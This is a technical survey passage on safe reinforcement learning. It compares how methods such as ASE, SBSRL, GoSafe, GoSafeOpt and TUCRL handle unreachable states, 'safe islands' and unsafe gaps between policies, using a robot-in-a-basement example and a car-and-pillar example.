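If the agent knows the risks exactly, the states that are safe under its own policy provably lie inside the set that the best policy could keep safe. This is not guaranteed when the risks are estimated. In Huh and Yang's test on a simulated robot arm, with α = 0.2, their exploring agent wrongly certified an average of 4.1% of all states as safe, compared with 7.3% for an agent without the Lyapunov constraint. In a simpler task, the exploring agent identified 44% of the truly safe states after 100 million steps, compared with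 34% for the unconstrained agent.

Huh and Yang's method does not use connectivity. They assume that every run ends after a finite time, so the agent never needs to return to where it started.

### Small sets that a policy rarely leaves

*Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies* (Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz, 2022) starts from a given policy and looks for a small set of states that contains most of the policy's runs from start to finish. The escape probability is the chance that a run of fixed length visits at least one state outside the set. A city could use such a set to decide where to install roadside sensors for self-driving cars, so that the sensors cover most journeys in full.

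"Safe" has a different meaning here because the method has no information about which states are harmful. If a robot rushed on the ramp all day, a set that it rarely left would have to include X. Cohen and colleagues therefore prove a limit on the escape probability rather than containment in the true safe set, which the method is not designed to ensure.

Finding the smallest set for a given escape probability ρ is NP-hard, even when runs last only two steps and all the probabilities are known. An approximation algorithm samples complete runs and adds the states of some of them to the set. It accepts a run that would add k new states with probability 1/k, so that long detours do not fill the set with rarely visited states. It stops when the estimated escape probability is low enough. Repeating this several times and keeping the smallest result gives, with probability at least 99%, a set slightly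 more than twice as large as the smallest possible one. Its escape probability is at most slightly more than 2ρ.

Using whole runs also makes the set connected in a limited sense. Every run begins in the same state, so the policy can reach every state in the set from the start without leaving the set. A simpler method that picks the most likely states at each step does not ensure this. On a grid of 900 cells, with the set limited to 60, it chose cells that were not connected, and no test run stayed inside the set. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm chose the cells of a few complete routes and so covered some runs. But those routes lead only from the start to the goal, and the set need not contain a way back.

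## Safe regions with no known safe route between them

ASE enters a region only if it can already prove that a safe way back exists. This rule also keeps the agent out of regions where it could stay safe and perhaps collect more reward. Roderick and colleagues call a region a safe island if the agent can stay safe there but has not certified a safe way back. The island is true if no safe way back exists, and false if one exists but the agent has not yet certified it.

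### Two basements that look the same

In the original five-state building, the basement is a true island because the only way out is a climb that can end in X. Suppose someone pads the stairs, so that B climb leads to C with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot in B. The robot can now keep climbing until it reaches C, which makes C down, B stay and B climb returnable. The true safe set grows from five pairs to eight, and only R rush remains outside it.

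The robot may not know this. Suppose it has enough data to certify the outcomes of C down and B stay, but no data on B climb. An agent that required only a closed set would add the first two pairs and might go down. Its only certified action would then be staying, which reveals nothing about climbing. If the practice stairs are next to the dock, the robot could no longer use certified actions to reach them, and they were its only means of learning that it could get out.

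From the inside, the padded basement looks the same as the original. Trying the climb would help the robot tell them apart, but in the original building each try has a 10% risk of damage. ASE's return loop avoids this problem by excluding C down and B stay until the robot also knows where B climb leads.

### Why false islands are worse for ASE's guarantee

Roderick and colleagues count a step as suboptimal if the agent's expected future reward is more than ε below what the best safe policy would earn from the same position. Because both are measured from the same position, an agent stranded on a true island can still match the best safe policy, which also has to stay there. If the island is false, the best safe policy may leave and earn far more than the stranded agent.

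Suppose staying at the dock earns 1 per step, staying in the basement earns 0.2, and everything else earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.95, the expected rewards from the basement are as follows.

| | Original basement (true island) | Padded basement (false island) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot that stays forever | 4 | 4 |
| Best safe policy | 4 | 17.95 |
| Shortfall at every step | 0 | 13.95 |

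The robot behaves the same way and earns the same reward in both buildings. Only the steps that took it downstairs count as suboptimal in the original building, but every later step also counts in the padded one, so there can be no limit on the number of suboptimal steps. A small island may also contain nothing similar enough to the exit for the agent to practise on.

True islands are still harmful. A robot at the dock could have earned 20, and going down leaves it with 4 in either building. Regret, measured against the best policy from the dock, would grow by 0.8 per step in both cases. Roderick and colleagues' definition leaves out most of the loss on a true island because it measures the agent's performance only from where it has ended up.

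### What the return requirement costs

The best safe behaviour may be on an island. Suppose the two rewards are swapped, so that staying in the basement earns 1 and staying at the dock earns 0.2. In the original building, a robot that goes down and stays there earns 18.05, counting from the dock. ASE never goes down, so it can earn at most 4, which is 78% less. It still satisfies its theorem, which compares it only with policies inside the true safe set.

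In the padded building, the basement belongs to the true safe set, so the requirement only delays the robot while it practises the climb. If the robot has nothing to practise on, ASE permanently rules out C down.

Roderick and colleagues considered a definition that would let the agent use true islands. If the best safe policy led onto one, the agent would have to follow that policy there while still avoiding false islands. To tell the two apart, it would have to examine every possible island and determine whether any way out is safe. They judged this too demanding in many practical settings, so they excluded islands altogether.

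Some islands would not need such a search. ASE is given the rewards in advance. If staying in the basement yields as much reward per step as any action in the building, no exit could improve on staying, and the robot can go down without knowing which kind of island it is. This works only if the rewards are correct and the task never changes, since the robot may be unable to come back for a different job. The return requirement therefore suits a machine that will do many different jobs over a long period, but it would rule out the whole mission of a probe built to descend into a crater once and transmit until its battery died.

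### Safe policies that are cut off from one another

A similar limit appears in methods that search over policies and restart the agent after every run. Suppose a car must pass a pillar while holding one steering angle. It can pass safely on the left or on the right, but every angle in between leads to a collision. Restarting prevents the car from getting stranded, but an algorithm that begins with a left-hand policy and changes it gradually cannot reach a right-hand one without a crash.

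*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds this limit into its guarantee. Its algorithm, SBSRL, learns the dynamics of a system with continuous states and actions. It draws enough possible models of the dynamics from a Gaussian process that at least one is probably close to the truth. It then accepts only policies whose expected total cost stays below a tightened threshold in every model. The theorem can require a very large number of models, but far fewer were enough in practice.

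SBSRL starts with some policies already known to be safe. Its theorem guarantees a policy within ε of the best one in the connected component, which contains every policy that can be changed continuously into one of the starting policies without the expected cost rising above d − ξ. Here d is the cost limit and ξ is a safety margin for learning and sampling errors.

Whether two regions are connected can depend on this margin. Suppose d is 10 and the highest expected cost of any policy on the route between two regions is 9.5. A margin of 1 excludes that policy and separates the regions, while a margin of 0.3 includes it and joins them. More samples and a smaller ε allow a smaller margin, so greater precision can bring better policies within the guarantee. Greater precision cannot help in the pillar example if the policies between the regions really are unsafe.

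The restriction applies only to what Vignola and colleagues prove. SBSRL searches over all policies, so it can choose one in another component if the learned model is accurate enough to certify that policy.

Their safety requirement is also weaker than ASE's because it limits the average cost over many runs. If a collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1, a policy that crashes in one run out of ten is acceptable.

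### Crossing the gap with a backup controller

The same barrier limits SafeOpt when engineers use it to tune a controller. SafeOpt certifies new settings with the same Lipschitz test that SafeMDP uses for states. If the Lipschitz constant is valid, every setting within the certified distance is safe, so SafeOpt never jumps over an unsafe gap, however narrow.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) reaches separate safe regions by monitoring the system during each experiment. It first runs SafeOpt, then starts experiments from other states to learn where its known controllers would keep the system safe. Finally, it tries controller settings that may be unsafe, and switches to a known controller as soon as the system reaches the border of the region where one is sure to work. If an experiment ends without a switch, the new setting is safe, and the algorithm explores the settings around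 it.

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to balance. After 20 SafeOpt experiments and 100 to map the safe states, the algorithm searched more widely and found a second safe area with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. In two runs, a method that allows failures found a similarly good controller after 28 and 18 experiments, but failed 10 and 7 times respectively.

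Mapping the safe states becomes impractical when a system has more than about three state variables. Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *GoSafeOpt*, avoid this step by reusing ordinary safe runs. If a controller passed through a state and stayed safe afterwards, it can serve as a backup for that state, however the system gets there. During a risky trial, the system in state x may continue only if some recorded state x_s and its controller satisfy

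l ≥ L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ),

where l is the lower bound on that controller's safety margin, L_x limits how fast the margin changes with the state, and Ξ is the furthest the system can move between measurements. Suppose a recorded run stayed at least 0.5 metres from a wall, L_x is 2 and Ξ is 0.05 metres. A new controller may then continue while the arm is within 0.2 metres of a state from that run.

Both papers prove that their algorithm finds the best safe controller, but only under a further condition. For GoSafe, the best controller's path must stay away from the border of the region where the algorithm can learn to guarantee a rescue. The car at the pillar may not meet this condition. Once it has turned far enough to the right, no left-hand policy can save it, so the backup takes over before that point and the car never completes a pass on the right. These methods reach separate regions of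 safe policies by staying in states where a known policy still works.

Sukhija and colleagues compared their algorithm, GoSafeOpt, with SafeOpt on a simulated robot arm, in 20 runs of 200 experiments each. SafeOpt hardly improved on its initial controller. GoSafeOpt found a separate safe region and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive grid search. About 99.9% of its experiments were safe, which suggests roughly four violations in 4,000, all during the local, SafeOpt-like stage. On a real arm, GoSafeOpt had no violations in three runs of 50 experiments each, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2% at 95% confidence. It also found a better controller there than a version of SafeOpt did, although nobody has shown that this task has separate safe regions.

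The backup keeps the system safe until the experiment ends, but doesn't necessarily return it to where it started. Both algorithms rely on a reset for that, and GoSafe also needs someone to start experiments from states it selects. Both also require safety to depend on the worst moment of a run. If safety instead depended on an accumulated cost, the costs before and after the switch to the backup could each be within the limit but exceed it when added together. SBSRL limits an accumulated cost, so this kind of backup cannot simply be added to it.

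### When the agent does not know which states it can reach

An optimistic agent can also waste time trying to get to states it can never reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) studies this problem without any safety requirement. In a standard taxi simulation, 100 of the 500 states are unreachable. UCRL, an optimistic algorithm, assigns the highest reward to states it has never visited, so the agent keeps trying to reach them. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to time.

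The TUCRL algorithm stops considering a transition to an unseen state once it has tried the state-action pair more than √(t/(|S||A|)) times, where t is the number of steps so far. With five states and two actions, this is 316 attempts after a million steps and 3,162 after 100 million. Because the threshold keeps rising, TUCRL occasionally considers excluded transitions again. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of time, and it needs no prior knowledge of which states are reachable. In the taxi simulation it learned as predicted, although the experiment used confidence intervals a hundred times narrower than the theory requires.

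Fruit and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can have logarithmic regret when a state is unreachable and also learn in reasonable time whenever it is reachable. In their example, one action earns 1/2 per step, while another earns nothing but may lead, with an unknown probability η, to a state that earns 1 per step. If η is zero, each attempt to reach that state loses 1/2 in reward, so an agent whose regret grows only logarithmically in that case can make only on the order of ln T attempts in T steps. But if η is 0.01, the agent needs about 100 attempts to succeed, and ln T reaches 100 only after about 10⁴³ steps. An agent that makes √T attempts reaches 100 after 10,000 steps.

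If every possible transition were known to have probability at least τ, the agent could permanently stop trying a transition after enough failures. With τ = 0.05, 135 failed attempts rule out the transition with 99.9% confidence.

Fruit and colleagues assume that the agent can return to its starting state from any state it can reach, so no region it reaches is truly cut off from the start. If an attempt to leave a region fails, their agent loses only some reward. A robot in a basement it does not understand cannot experiment as freely, because a failed first attempt to leave could make it unable to try again.

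### What a reset, a backup and outside data can each do

These resources solve different problems, as the two basements and the pillar show.

| Resource | True island | False island | Safe policies across an unsafe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after each run | The robot can use the island until the run ends | The robot loses at most the rest of the run | Each trial starts afresh, but the gap remains |
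| Backup controller | Keeps the robot safe but gives it no way home | Helps it leave only if a known controller already can | Allows a crossing where a known controller can always take over |
| Outside data | Cannot create an exit | Can certify the exit in advance | Can provide a safe starting policy on the far side |

Outside data are the best remedy for a false island. If another robot of the same type has recorded enough climbs on the padded stairs, the robot can certify B climb from those records and go down without having practised. SBSRL's guarantee covers every component that contains a starting policy, so if prior data certified one policy on each side of the pillar, the guarantee would cover both sides. Vignola and colleagues used recorded drives to prepare a real remote-controlled car, which then improved on its initial policy while staying within its cost limit in three trials.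 Such data help only if they describe the same system or the designer has a valid bound on the difference between the two systems.

A true island is usable only with a reset. If the higher reward is in the basement and someone carries the robot back to the dock every 100 steps, the robot can earn 98 per run by going down, compared with 20 by staying at the dock. A reset that works from every undamaged state is in effect one more safe action leading home, so it makes every closed safe set returnable. The true safe set of the original building would then grow to include C down and B stay. R rush and B climb would remain excluded, because carrying a wrecked robot home does not undo the damage. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that manual resets are difficult to arrange in practice.
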